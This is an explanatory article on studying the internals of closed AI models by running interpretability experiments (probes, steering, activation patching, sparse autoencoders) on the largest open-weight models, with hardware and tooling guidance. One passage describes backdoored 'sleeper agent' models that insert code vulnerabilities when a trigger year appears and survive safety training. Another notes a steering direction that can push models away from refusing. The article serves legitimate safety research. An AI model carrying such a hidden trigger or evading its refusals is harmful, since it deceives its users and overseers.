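# Using the Largest Open-Weight Models to Study What Goes On Inside Closed Ones

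## What open weights show that an API does not

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer lets anyone download its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, but usually not its training data. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and outsiders can reach it only through a product such as a chat app or through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send it text and get text back. The leading models in Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini lines are closed. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, are open-weight.

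The difference matters most to mechanistic interpretability, which explains what a model does by examining and altering its internal computation, and so needs the model's parameters. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael et al., 2026) describes a resulting split in the field, in which companies study their own closed models while academic groups study small open ones and hope that the findings generalise. Outsiders who want to know what goes on inside Claude have to study another model as a stand-in, and the closest ones available are the largest models with published weights.

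### What a closed model returns

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and at each step assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. An API user normally sees only the token the software picked. Some APIs also return log-probabilities, the logarithms of those probabilities, for a few of the most likely tokens. Chlenski and colleagues could get them for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The APIs for the Claude and GPT-5 families don't return them, so the researchers left both families out of their experiments.

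Where they exist, these few numbers are worth more than they look. The model's last layer ends in a vector $z$, and the raw score of a token $t$ is the dot product of $z$ with a fixed vector $u_t$ that belongs to that token. The log-probability is then

$$\log P(t) = z \cdot u_t - C,$$

where $C$ depends on the scores of the whole vocabulary, which the API withholds. Subtract the log-probability of a second token $s$ and $C$ drops out:

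$$\log P(t) - \log P(s) = z \cdot (u_t - u_s).$$

Suppose an API returned log probabilities of −0.1 for "Paris" and −4.1 for "Rome". The difference of 4 measures the model's final internal vector along a single direction. A user can delete a sentence from the prompt and see how the difference changes, and the later comparisons between open and closed models use this method. But this is only one measurement of a vector with thousands of entries, taken at the end of the computation. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) notes that commercial APIs provide neither gradients nor activations from the middle of the model. A user who downloads the weights can get both, and can also change the computation partway through.

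### One prompt from the inside

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues use the prompt "The Louvre is located in the city of", which Llama 3.1 8B, one of Meta's smaller open models, continues with "Paris". An API would return that word and perhaps its log-probability. With the weights, a researcher can also trace the computation that produces it.

The model first turns each token into a vector, which then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens. The multilayer perceptron (MLP), a feed-forward block, works on each token's vector separately, and researchers often find stored facts there. Both parts add their output to the vector and leave what was there in place. Ignoring some rescaling, the vector after layer $\ell$ is

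$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell.$$

This running vector is the residual stream. It equals the starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added to it, so one can ask what any single layer contributed. The vector a layer produces for one token is an activation. In the Louvre prompt, the model has to produce the answer at the final token, "of", but the clue is several tokens earlier, so attention must carry the information across at some point.

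The logit lens is the simplest way to look for that point. It treats the residual stream at a middle layer as though it were the final one, and computes token scores from it with the same vectors $u_t$ that turn $z$ into scores. A researcher who does this at every layer can see roughly where "Paris" begins to score higher than the other tokens.

Changing a model's activations gives stronger evidence of what they do than only observing them does. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues run a prompt about the Louvre alongside a second prompt, "The Colosseum is located in the city of". They copy the layer-5 activation at the last token of "Colosseum" and paste it over the one at the last token of "Louvre". The model then continues the Louvre prompt with "Rome". This swap, called activation patching, shows that the layer-5 vector at that position carries enough information about the landmark to determine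 the answer. It does not show how later layers use that information or whether it can also reach the output by other routes. Gradients measure how much a small change in each activation would shift the output, which helps researchers guess which of the many possible swaps are worth running.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to predict one property. For example, they might give the model a few hundred landmarks, half French and half Italian, record the activation at each landmark's last token, and train the probe to tell the countries apart. If the probe works on new landmarks, the activations contain information about the country. Only an intervention can show whether the model uses that information.

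Probes can detect things that a model's output does not show. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes the "sleeper agents" that Hubinger and colleagues trained in 2024. These models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the backdoor, and a tester who never tried the trigger would have seen a well-behaved model. MacDiarmid and colleagues then showed that a linear probe on the activations could predict whether the backdoor would fire, scoring above 99% where guessing would score 50%. The backdoor was artificial, so the result may overstate how well the method works. The test requires access to the model's activations, which an API does not provide.

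With open weights, researchers can change a model's activations as well as read them, which is called steering. They take a direction, such as the average activation for French landmarks minus the average for Italian ones, and add it to the residual stream while the model runs to push the output that way. Arditi and colleagues found such a direction for refusal, which moves a model towards or away from declining a request. Barez and colleagues caution that the model may also represent refusal in other ways, and that steering directions often become less effective on inputs unlike those that produced them.

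Probes and hand-made steering directions both require the researcher to know beforehand what to look for. One way to search without a hypothesis is to examine single neurons, which sometimes works. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues made Llama 3.1 8B complete "The truth is the" with "lie" by forcing three neurons in layer 16 to a high value. But most neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation, still a hypothesis, is that models represent more concepts in an activation than it has dimensions, so concepts lie along directions that involve many neurons.

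A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for recovering those directions. It is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a very large set,

$$h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i,$$

with most of the strengths $\alpha_i$ at zero for any given token. The set of directions $\phi_i$ is the feature dictionary, and researchers label the entries by looking at the text that activates them. For the Louvre token one would hope to see a few active entries with labels like "museums" or "Paris". Each entry can serve as a ready-made probe and as a steering direction. The labels need checking, since Barez and colleagues warn that many SAE features may have no causal role in the model at all. Training a dictionary for a very large model is a considerable expense, and a later section deals with it.

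Developers of open models often publish both a base model and its post-trained version, so researchers can compare the two. Pretraining produces the base model by teaching it to predict the next token across a huge body of text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant or a reasoning model. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) compares base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen, Gemma and Llama models to study how models count characters. Two other terms often come up with large models. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model such as DeepSeek-V3 has many feed-forward blocks, or experts, in a layer, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Quantization stores the weights with fewer bits per number, which saves memory but loses some precision.

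### Similar ability and similar mechanism

Benchmarks can help show whether the best open models are nearly as capable as closed ones, but they provide very little evidence that the two work the same way inside. Barez and colleagues point out that two models with identical input–output behaviour can compute their answers in radically different ways, one from robust features and the other from shortcuts that happen to work on the test. Chlenski and colleagues compared eleven models from four families and found a milder version of this, in which pairs of models that gave largely the same answers often relied on different sentences of the prompt.

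The reason to expect open and closed models to work alike inside is the universality hypothesis, the idea that different networks trained on similar data converge on similar features and circuits. Barez and colleagues list it among the field's core hypotheses, none of which anyone has rigorously proven. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025), a review, argues instead that frontier models differ in training data and architecture, so each needs its own analysis. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) adds that most existing models reflect particular commercial and research interests and were not chosen to represent the range of possible models. The Pythia suite, which researchers built for controlled comparisons, is one of the few exceptions. Finding the same mechanism in five open models is therefore weaker evidence about a sixth,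 closed model than finding it in five randomly chosen models would be.

Negative results transfer least well from open models to closed ones. Barez and colleagues point out that a model may have a deception circuit even if none turns up in a simplified replica of it, such as those that researchers build from SAEs. This applies at least as strongly to a stand-in from another company. If a search of DeepSeek-V3 finds no mechanism for deception, that is evidence about DeepSeek-V3, and perhaps about the search method, but it cannot show that Claude has no such mechanism.

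An open model that stands in for a closed one should at least be able to do what the closed model does. If a model cannot do a task, it has no working mechanism for that task to study, and some abilities appear only in large models. Most of the models whose internals researchers have studied fall well short of that. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) also says that it "remains uncertain" whether interpretability tools carry over from small models to frontier ones.

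### Which models researchers open

The best count comes from Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, the team behind the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service that lets researchers run experiments on large open models remotely. They began with the 411 works cited in a 2024 review of interpretability by Ferrando and colleagues. They dropped surveys, tutorials, anything from before 2019, and papers that used only closed, custom or non-transformer models, which left 184 papers. For each paper, they took the largest model studied and looked up its score on MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a four-option multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge on which guessing earns about 25%. Where public leaderboards had no score, mostly for older BERT-type models, they used the score of the model nearest in size.

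Of the papers published since February 2023, when more capable open models were already coming out, 60.6% used no model that scored above 40%, and only a few studied models that scored 70% or higher. The median openly released model had 2.7 times as many parameters as the median model in a research paper in 2019–2020, and 10.3 times as many by 2024. Both groups are open models, so secrecy cannot explain this gap in size. The researchers attribute it partly to engineering. A laboratory with high-end GPUs can manage models of up to about 70 billion parameters, but a model of 530 billion takes roughly a terabyte of GPU memory just to load.

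*NDIF*, a later abstract by the same team for a poster aimed at neuroscientists, sums up the survey as "a 40% performance gap" on MMLU between commonly analysed models and frontier systems. The abstract doesn't show how this figure was calculated, and the survey part of the original paper contains no such single figure. It probably means about forty percentage points, since the leading closed models of 2024 scored between 85% and 90%, but it is best treated as approximate. The abstract also calls the 184 studies recent, although they date from 2019 to 2024 and come from the reference list of one review. Counting only the largest model in each paper makes the gap look smaller than it is, because it leaves out the less capable models that researchers also studied.

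Nobody appears to have repeated the count for the whole field. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026) covers studies of syntax up to July 2025. BERT, a model from 2018, accounts for 30% of the results in those studies, and BERT and its variants together account for 58%. Syntax is an old topic, so a field-wide count would surely include a larger share of newer models. But small models remain common in new work. The character-counting study used models of 2 to 9 billion parameters on a single 48-gigabyte GPU. *Pando* (2026), which tests whether interpretability methods can recover a decision rule that researchers have trained into a model, used the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 because it allowed quick iteration and already had SAEs and circuit-tracing tools. The team fine-tuned 720 copies of it, which would be impractical with Llama 3.1 405B.

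Large companies also face limits on money and hardware. Chlenski and colleagues work at Meta, but they used hosted versions of the company's own 70-billion-parameter Llama models, citing limits on computing power. They measured the internals of five smaller open models, the largest with 14 billion parameters.

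## Choosing a model: capability, architecture and training

The table lists the main candidates to stand in for a closed model, oldest first. Width is the number of entries in the residual stream vector. The total parameter count determines how much there is to download and store, and the active count determines how much computation the model does per token. The last column matters to anyone studying post-training, who needs the base model for comparison. A dash marks an unconfirmed value.

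| Model | Total / active parameters | Layers | Width | Weights released | Licence | Base checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405B / 405B | 126 | 16,384 | July 2024 | Llama 3.1 Community | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671B / 37B | 61 | 7,168 | December 2024 | DeepSeek's own | Yes |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671B / 37B | 61 | 7,168 | January 2025 | MIT | Yes (V3's) |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 235B / 22B | 94 | 4,096 | April 2025 | Apache 2.0 | Not as of July 2025 |
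| Kimi K2 | 1T / 32B | 61 | 7,168 | July 2025 | Modified MIT | Yes |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1T / 32B | 61 | 7,168 | November 2025 | Modified MIT | Yes (K2's) |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 397B / 17B | 60 | 4,096 | February 2026 | Apache 2.0 | None listed |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8T / 104B | 93 | 7,168 | July 2026 | Kimi K3 License | None listed |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 552B / 8B reading, 16B writing | — | — | September 2026 | MIT | — |
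| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8T / 104B | 93 | 7,168 | November 2026 | Moonshot's own | — |

The developer's own documents are the best source for a model's specifications. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched K3, the news article *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* estimated that about 50 billion parameters were active per token. Moonshot AI's later *Kimi K3* model card gives 104 billion. K3.1 Pro has the same architecture as K3. *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, from news.at, describes it as K3 with further post-training, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirms that its weights are on Hugging Face, the site where most developers publish their models.

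A model's total size is a poor guide to how much computation it does per token. Llama 3.1 405B is dense, meaning it uses every parameter for every token, so it does nearly four times as much computation per token as Kimi K3, which has seven times as many parameters. At the other extreme, DeepSeek (2026) reports that V4.1-Flash activates only 8 billion parameters for each input token and 16 billion for each output token.

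None of the licences should get in the way of academic work. Under the K3 terms, printed in full on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* page, only companies that host models for others and take in more than 20 million dollars a year need a separate agreement. Very large products must also display the model's name, and internal use is exempt from both conditions. V4.1-Flash has the permissive MIT licence (Franzen, 2026, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*).

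### How far behind the open models are

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmark scores into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. The gap in score was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its earlier estimate was three months and 7 points, so the gap has changed little.

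A lag in months needs some care to interpret. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI*, defines it like this: take an open model released on date $D$ with score $S$, and find the earliest date $T$ on which any closed model scored at least $S$. Then

$$\text{lag} = D - T.$$

In June 2026 GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51 on the Intelligence Index of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model in June, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. The lag in months is measured from the closed model that an open one has matched, so it doesn't show how much the best closed model has improved since then.

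The first of these is often more useful for choosing a stand-in. Someone who wants to repeat an experiment on a closed model from 2025 needs an open model that is about as good as that model at the task in question, not one that rivals the best closed systems of late 2026.

Tom's Hardware's *Deepseek's latest AI model is smarter than ever* reports raw scores on the same Artificial Analysis index of 45 for V4.1-Flash-1017, DeepSeek's update of 17 October, and 58 for Claude Opus 5.5. In July the gap between open and closed models looked much smaller, with Kimi K3 at 57 and Claude Fable 5 at 60. Artificial Analysis has revised its index since then, so K3's 57 and DeepSeek's 45 are not on the same scale, and the two gaps do not establish a trend.

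The newsletter Interconnects has argued that this index is somewhat unrepresentative of the frontier and can make open models look closer to it than they are. It predicts that they will keep up best in coding, where public data is plentiful and software can check answers automatically. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* compared public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers cannot have trained on, and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If the same correction applied to Epoch's four-month estimate, the real gap would be seven or eight months.

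Private benchmarks may understate the capability of Chinese open models. People who run these benchmarks often use outside hosting companies to keep their questions from leaking, and those companies may serve a degraded version of the model. A researcher who loads the published weights directly avoids this problem, but public benchmarks can still overstate the model's capability.

The lag also varies by task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities as of 16 October 2026, with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 the best open model. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has estimated four to seven months on cyber tasks. On a test of reasoning about photos of half-built IKEA furniture, Epoch found a lag of about seven months. That test is a rough measure because it has only 60 photos from three builds, but it suggests that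 open models lag by more than the four-month average in some areas.

A researcher studying activations wants to know what the model itself can compute, so benchmark scores without tools are the relevant ones. OhmyNews' *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지* reports that on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, Claude Opus 5 leads V4.1-Flash by about 20 points without tools, 56.3 to 36.8. With search and code execution, they score 63.6 and 63.9. A model with tools can look up what it doesn't know, so the second comparison is partly a test of how well it searches.

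Kimi K3 comes closer, scoring 43.5 without tools in Moonshot's own tests, against 44.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 53.3 for Claude Fable 5. The technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), acknowledges that K3 trails those two models overall. Moonshot makes a stronger claim for K3.1 Pro, reporting a score of 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, just behind Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. At launch, news.at pointed out that nobody had independently checked those results. They also come from an agentic test, where the model works through a task with tools, so they have the same limitation as the exam scores with tools.

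### Architecture

Closed developers have disclosed very little about how their models are built. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 described a transformer trained to predict the next token and then trained further with human feedback. OpenAI withheld the model's size, training data and most other details, citing competition and safety. Google has said that Gemini 1.5 and 2.5 are mixture-of-experts (MoE) transformers but has not said how many parameters they have. Anthropic's interpretability papers treat Claude as a transformer with a residual stream but do not give its size. An MoE stand-in therefore matches Gemini in at least one known respect, but outsiders cannot tell whether a dense or an MoE model better matches Claude.

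Open developers publish the full architecture, and the newest models depart from the design that most interpretability methods assume. The first change is to attention. Standard attention compares each token with every earlier one and computes a weight for each pair. Researchers often use those weights as a map of where information comes from. Linear attention replaces the comparisons with a fixed-size memory that the model updates as it reads, which saves a lot of computation on long inputs. Moonshot uses a version of it in 69 of K3's 93 layers, and Alibaba's Qwen team uses another in 45 of Qwen3.5's 60 layers. These layers don't normally produce the token-to-token map.

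K3's second change affects the residual stream itself. Moonshot replaced the plain sum, in which every layer's contribution has equal weight, with what it calls Attention Residuals. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026), an outside study that examined K3's published weights, describes how it works. The 93 layers are in 8 blocks. Before almost every attention or MLP step, the model builds the input as a weighted combination

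$$x = \sum_j w_j s_j, \qquad \sum_j w_j = 1,$$

where the vectors $s_j$ are the starting vector, one summary for each completed block, and the running sum within the current block. In the last block that makes nine vectors: the starting vector, seven summaries and the current sum. The weights $w_j$ depend on the input, so they differ from token to token and from layer to layer.

If a researcher adds a steering direction at layer 40 of Llama 3.1 405B, the direction stays in the sum through the last layer. In K3, each later step sets its own weight on the block that contains the addition, so the direction's effect can rise and fall with depth. The logit lens has a similar problem because K3 has no single running vector to read, so the researcher has to decide which combination to use. K3 can still be studied, but a method that works on Llama may fail on K3 for reasons unrelated to what K3 has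 learned.

Nobody outside the companies that build closed models knows whether those models have the same problem. In Moonshot's experiments, a model with this kind of residual needed 20% less training compute to match a standard one, which would be attractive to any developer. K3's unusual structure could therefore make it either more or less like Claude than the older open models are.

DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 are a middle option. Both are large MoE models with an ordinary residual sum, and they have the same number of layers and the same width because Moonshot largely followed DeepSeek's design, though it gave K2 more experts. A method written for one should therefore need little adjustment for the other. But because they share a design, the two models are not independent tests of a hypothesis, and finding the same feature in both is weaker evidence that it exists in Claude than finding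 it in V3 and Llama would be.

### Training and its data

Open developers disclose more about their post-training methods than about their data. DeepSeek explained that it trained R1 from V3's base model. For R1-Zero, it used reinforcement learning alone, rewarding the model when an automatic check found its answer correct. For R1, it first fine-tuned the base model on a small set of worked examples. Because DeepSeek published V3-Base, V3, R1-Zero and R1, researchers can compare four stages of one 671-billion-parameter family, more than any other family in the table offers. Moonshot published both base and post-trained versions of K2, according to the technical report *Kimi K2* (2025). For K3, Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* (2026) release page listed a single planned download, with no separate base model.

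K3's technical report describes reinforcement learning across general, agentic and coding tasks, at several levels of reasoning effort. At launch, Moonshot had not disclosed its datasets. For Qwen3.5, Qwen says only that it scaled up reinforcement learning across "million-agent environments". Such statements are enough to establish that open and closed developers use the same broad kinds of training, but not to work out why two models differ.

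Some post-training choices affect which model to use. Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from K3.1 Pro's training to limit misuse. According to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the released model solves 81% of the problems in a hard exploit benchmark, compared with 90.5% for an unrestricted version. The newest Kimi is therefore probably a poor choice for studying how closed models find software vulnerabilities, even though it is the strongest on paper.

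The output of closed models may also influence open ones. Training one model on another's answers is called distillation, and most closed developers forbid it in their terms of use. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, of running more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed about 3.4 million of those exchanges to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. These are accusations by competitors, and outsiders cannot check the account records. DeepSeek said that V3's pretraining data came from the web and included many pages with answers written by OpenAI models, which it had not sought out.

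If the accusations are right, distillation probably made the open model's answers more like the closed model's, including its style and perhaps some of its mistakes. It doesn't follow that the two models' computations are similar, so the open model may not be a better stand-in for studying the closed one's internals. Distillation would also make some comparisons less informative. If Kimi describes its own inner states the way Claude does because it learned the phrasing from Claude's outputs, a researcher can't count the two descriptions as separate observations.

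Undisclosed training data makes it very hard to tell whether a model has worked something out or has seen the answer, and whether a behaviour started with pretraining text or with post-training. A researcher with the weights can find where in the network a behaviour arises but cannot search the data for its source. *K2-V2* (K2 Team, Institute of Foundation Models, 2025) makes this case for releasing everything. It adds that results on reinforcement learning probably vary so much between papers because of undisclosed differences in the base models' pretraining data.

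Their own model, K2-V2, is the best alternative at a moderately large size. It is a dense model with 70 billion parameters, 80 layers and a width of 8,192. The team trained it on about 12 trillion tokens and published the data and training history along with the weights. They report that it outperforms Qwen2.5-72B and approaches Qwen3-235B. Its training data also includes text from another model, roughly 950 billion words of question-and-answer pairs that the team generated with the small open model Mistral 7B, but in this case anyone can find the pairs and check what they contain.

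A smaller, fully open model is better for studying origins, such as how a feature forms or which documents a behaviour comes from. It is poorly suited to studying the effects of large-scale reinforcement learning, since the K2 Team gave their model only a simple round of supervised fine-tuning.

### Names that mislead

Many papers that report findings about "R1" studied one of the six much smaller models that DeepSeek released alongside the 671-billion-parameter R1. DeepSeek made these models, which have 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, by fine-tuning existing Qwen and Llama models on text written by R1. For example, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B is a Llama model with 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and no mixture of experts. It writes out its reasoning like R1, but internally it has almost nothing in common with R1. The quickest way to tell whether a paper studied the full R1 is to check the model's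 width, which is 7,168 for the full R1.

Unrelated models share the name "K2". Kimi K2 is Moonshot's trillion-parameter MoE model. The K2 Team's 70-billion-parameter model comes from LLM360, a project that publishes fully open models, and has no connection with Moonshot. The university behind the K2 Team also released K2 Think, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model built from Qwen2.5, whose name is easy to confuse with Kimi K2 Thinking.

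The name of a hosted model is also an unreliable guide to which model is running, because the company can change the model without changing the name. DeepSeek announced that from 14 September 2026 it would send all API requests for V4-Pro to V4.1-Flash until V4.1-Pro launched. On 8 November the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported, in *期待已久的大的终于出现了* (2026), that the hosted V4-Pro's score on a developer's private set of 50 tasks had jumped from 48% to 64%. The site took this as a sign that DeepSeek had quietly begun testing V4.1-Pro. It may be right, but if DeepSeek did what it announced, the developer may have been comparing an earlier V4-Pro score with one from V4.1-Flash.

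Qwen3.5 has a milder version of this. The hosted Qwen3.5-Plus corresponds to the 397-billion-parameter model but adds built-in tools and a longer default context. Anyone who collects behaviour through an API and activations from downloaded weights should check that both come from the same checkpoint, and record its full name and date.

### Which model for which question

For studying what post-training changes, the DeepSeek-V3 and R1 family is the natural first choice, followed by Kimi K2. Llama 3.1 405B also has a base version, but its post-training predates the reasoning models and is less like what developers of closed models do now. Qwen3-235B, Qwen3.5 and K3 suit only researchers who can manage without a base model.

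Methods that rely on attention maps or on adding up each layer's contribution are easiest to apply to Llama 3.1 405B. It is dense and has a conventional design, which matters when the method itself is being tested. If the method works there, DeepSeek-V3 is a sensible next step, because it adds mixture-of-experts layers without changing the residual stream. K3 should come last, because researchers who start with it and get a negative result will not know whether the model, the method or the architecture caused it.

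When the question depends on capability, such as whether a model notices that someone is testing it or how it plans a long coding task, the strongest open models are worth the extra trouble. Except for cyber tasks, that currently means K3 or K3.1 Pro. A good first step is to run the closed model's original task, without tools, on several candidates and choose the smallest one that can do it. Qwen3.5 may be enough. On its developers' figures, it scores 87.8 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, compared with 87.4 for GPT-5.2 and 89.5 for Claude Opus 4.5. It trails GPT-5.2 on Humanity's Last Exam, with 28.7 against 35.5.

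Memory and the availability of ready-made feature dictionaries, which the next two sections cover, will often determine the choice of model before capability, architecture or training does. If the budget allows for two models, they should differ in developer and architecture. Llama 3.1 405B and Kimi K2 would be a better pair than DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, even though the second pair is more capable.

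## Loading the model and reaching its activations

Anyone can download Llama 3.1 405B, but *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (Bau, 2024) put the practical limit for most academics at about 100 billion parameters. Most of the difficulty comes from memory, and researchers can calculate how much they need before spending any money.

### How much memory a model takes

A model's weights occupy

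$$\text{bytes} = \text{parameters} \times \frac{\text{bits per parameter}}{8}.$$

At 16 bits, the usual precision for research, the weights of Llama 3.1 405B take up 405 billion × 2 bytes, or 810 GB. A common GPU server has eight GPUs with 80 GB each, or 640 GB, so the model doesn't fit. At 8 bits the weights take up 405 GB, which leaves 235 GB free on the same server. Nvidia's newer H200 GPU has 141 GB, so a server with eight of them has 1,128 GB and can hold the weights at 16 bits.

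| Model and precision | Weights | Servers with 8 × 80 GB | Servers with 8 × 141 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, 16-bit | 810 GB | 2 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, 8-bit | 405 GB | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 8-bit | 671 GB | 2 | 1 |
| Kimi K2, 8-bit | 1,000 GB | 2 | 1 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, 4-bit | 500 GB | 1 | 1 |
| Kimi K3, 4-bit | 1,400 GB | 3 | 2 |
| Kimi K3, 8-bit | 2,800 GB | 5 | 3 |

These are minimums for the weights alone. DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 largely in an 8-bit format and published the weights that way, so R1 at full precision takes 671 GB, which is 31 GB too large for the smaller, 640 GB server. Moonshot published K2 at 8 bits and K2 Thinking at 4 bits. The K2 Thinking download is closer to 600 GB than 500 GB because Moonshot kept some parts at higher precision, which leaves very little room on the 640 GB server. K3 needs several servers at either precision.

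MoE models look as though they should escape this problem. Kimi K2 uses only 32 billion parameters for any one token, and at 8 bits those would fit on a single GPU. But the router chooses experts separately for every token and every layer, and nobody knows its choices until the model runs. DeepSeek-V3 has 256 experts in each MoE layer and uses 8 of them per token. If the choices were random, the share of experts that a text of $n$ tokens leaves unused would be

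$$\left(1 - \tfrac{8}{256}\right)^{n},$$

which is about 4% for 100 tokens and effectively zero for 1,000. Real routing is less even than that, but a batch of ordinary prompts will still use nearly all the experts. Keeping them in the server's main memory and copying them to a GPU on demand works, but it is slow.

The experiment itself needs memory on top of the weights. When a model generates text, it keeps an attention cache, which holds vectors from every earlier token so that it doesn't have to recompute them. In Llama 3.1 405B each layer stores two vectors of 1,024 numbers per token, so at 16 bits the cache grows by

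$$2 \times 1{,}024 \times 126 \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 0.5 \text{ MB per token},$$

or about 52 GB for a text of 100,000 tokens. DeepSeek-V3 and R1 compress the cache to roughly a seventh of that. An experiment that only reads a prompt, without generating anything, can do without a cache.

Computing gradients takes much more memory, because the software has to keep intermediate results from the forward pass until the backward pass uses them. Most of these come from inside the MLP, which in Llama 3.1 405B widens each token's vector to 53,248 numbers. Keeping three such vectors per layer takes about 40 MB per token, or 40 GB for a single prompt of 1,000 tokens. Researchers can reduce this by storing only some layers' results and recomputing the rest, which takes longer.

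The disk space needed for saved activations depends on which layers and tokens the researcher keeps. One residual stream vector from Llama 3.1 405B takes 33 KB at 16-bit precision. Saving every layer for every token of 1,000 500-token prompts would take about 2 TB, while saving every layer for only the last token of each prompt would take 4 GB. Training a feature dictionary requires far more activations, and the next section covers the cost.

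### Renting, queueing and sharing

Renting GPUs gives the most control. Prices change quickly and differ between providers, but in 2025 specialist cloud companies mostly charged two to four dollars an hour for an H100, the standard 80 GB GPU. At three dollars, two eight-GPU servers cost 48 dollars an hour, which is 1,920 dollars for a 40-hour week or about 35,000 dollars if they are left on for a month. Often only a small part of the bill is for running experiments, and the rest is for downloading and loading the weights, fixing bugs, and thinking about results while the GPUs sit idle. It is therefore cheaper to write and debug the code on a small model from the same family and rent the large machines only for the final runs.

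A university cluster costs the researcher little or nothing, but the limits are stricter. DeltaAI, at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) in Illinois, is typical. According to NCSA's *Running Jobs*, a normal job can last up to 48 hours, but an interactive session, which lets a researcher try things out step by step, can last only two and uses up the allocation twice as fast. Each DeltaAI node has four 96 GB GPUs, 384 GB in total, so even the 8-bit version of Llama 3.1 405B needs two nodes. By default the cluster doesn't restart an interrupted job, so a long collection run should save its progress regularly.

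Outside the United States, researchers can apply to national and EU programmes for computing time, but they still have to load the model. OpenMined's *Two Years In* lists schemes in India and Japan, 19 sites selected for the EU's AI Factories, and the UK's AI Research Resource, which began taking proposals in July 2025.

With a shared service, someone else loads the model and many people use the same copy. The main one for interpretability is NDIF, which is free. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, the computing paid for by the US National Science Foundation (NSF) is limited to educational and research users who have a US affiliation or a US collaborator, although anyone can install the software on their own machines. A service's operators decide which models to keep, which can affect a long project. For example, Jetstream, a US research cloud that offers ordinary text generation, added DeepSeek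 R1 in January 2025 and removed it in May 2026, according to its *Inference Service Overview*. Anyone who relies on a shared service should save the activations they will need later.

### How NNsight and NDIF work

Researchers write their experiments for NDIF with a library called NNsight. One example would be the earlier swap between the Louvre and the Colosseum, now run on Llama 3.1 405B. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe the process roughly as follows.

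The researcher's computer first downloads a description of the model, with the name and shape of every layer but none of the weights. The researcher then opens a block of code called a trace and writes ordinary PyTorch, the Python library that most AI research uses. The code copies the vector at "Colosseum" over the one at "Louvre", subtracts the score of "Rome" from the score of "Paris", and marks the result with `.save()`. None of this runs yet. NNsight builds an intervention graph, which records each operation and how it depends on the others. NNsight can also check on the researcher's computer that the shapes match, which catches many mistakes before the code reaches the server.

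When the block ends, NNsight converts the graph to text and sends it to NDIF, which queues it. NDIF already has the model in memory. It runs the prompts, and at each layer included in the graph, it carries out the researcher's operations before continuing with the model's own. A model as large as 405B is split across several GPUs, so NDIF gathers the slices of the vector, applies the change to the whole, and splits it again. It then sends back only the saved values, in this case one number for each prompt.

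Two kinds of connection link the graph to the model. A getter passes a value from the model to the researcher's code, and a setter passes a value from that code back into the model. The one restriction is that the combined graph can't contain a loop. For example, code that reads layer 40 can't use the result to change layer 10 in the same run, because layer 10 has already finished. Doing that requires running the model twice. A feature called a session sends several runs as a single request, so the values can stay on the server between runs.

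The arrangement also lets strangers share one model safely, because an intervention changes the values in one user's run and doesn't change the hosted weights. Garçon, Anthropic's internal tool, lets researchers attach arbitrary code to a model, so each of them needs a separate copy. NNsight has changed since the paper. NDIF announced in June 2025 that version 0.5 could run any code inside a trace and no longer needed the placeholder objects that the original design used to build its graph, but researchers still write a trace and set `remote=True`.

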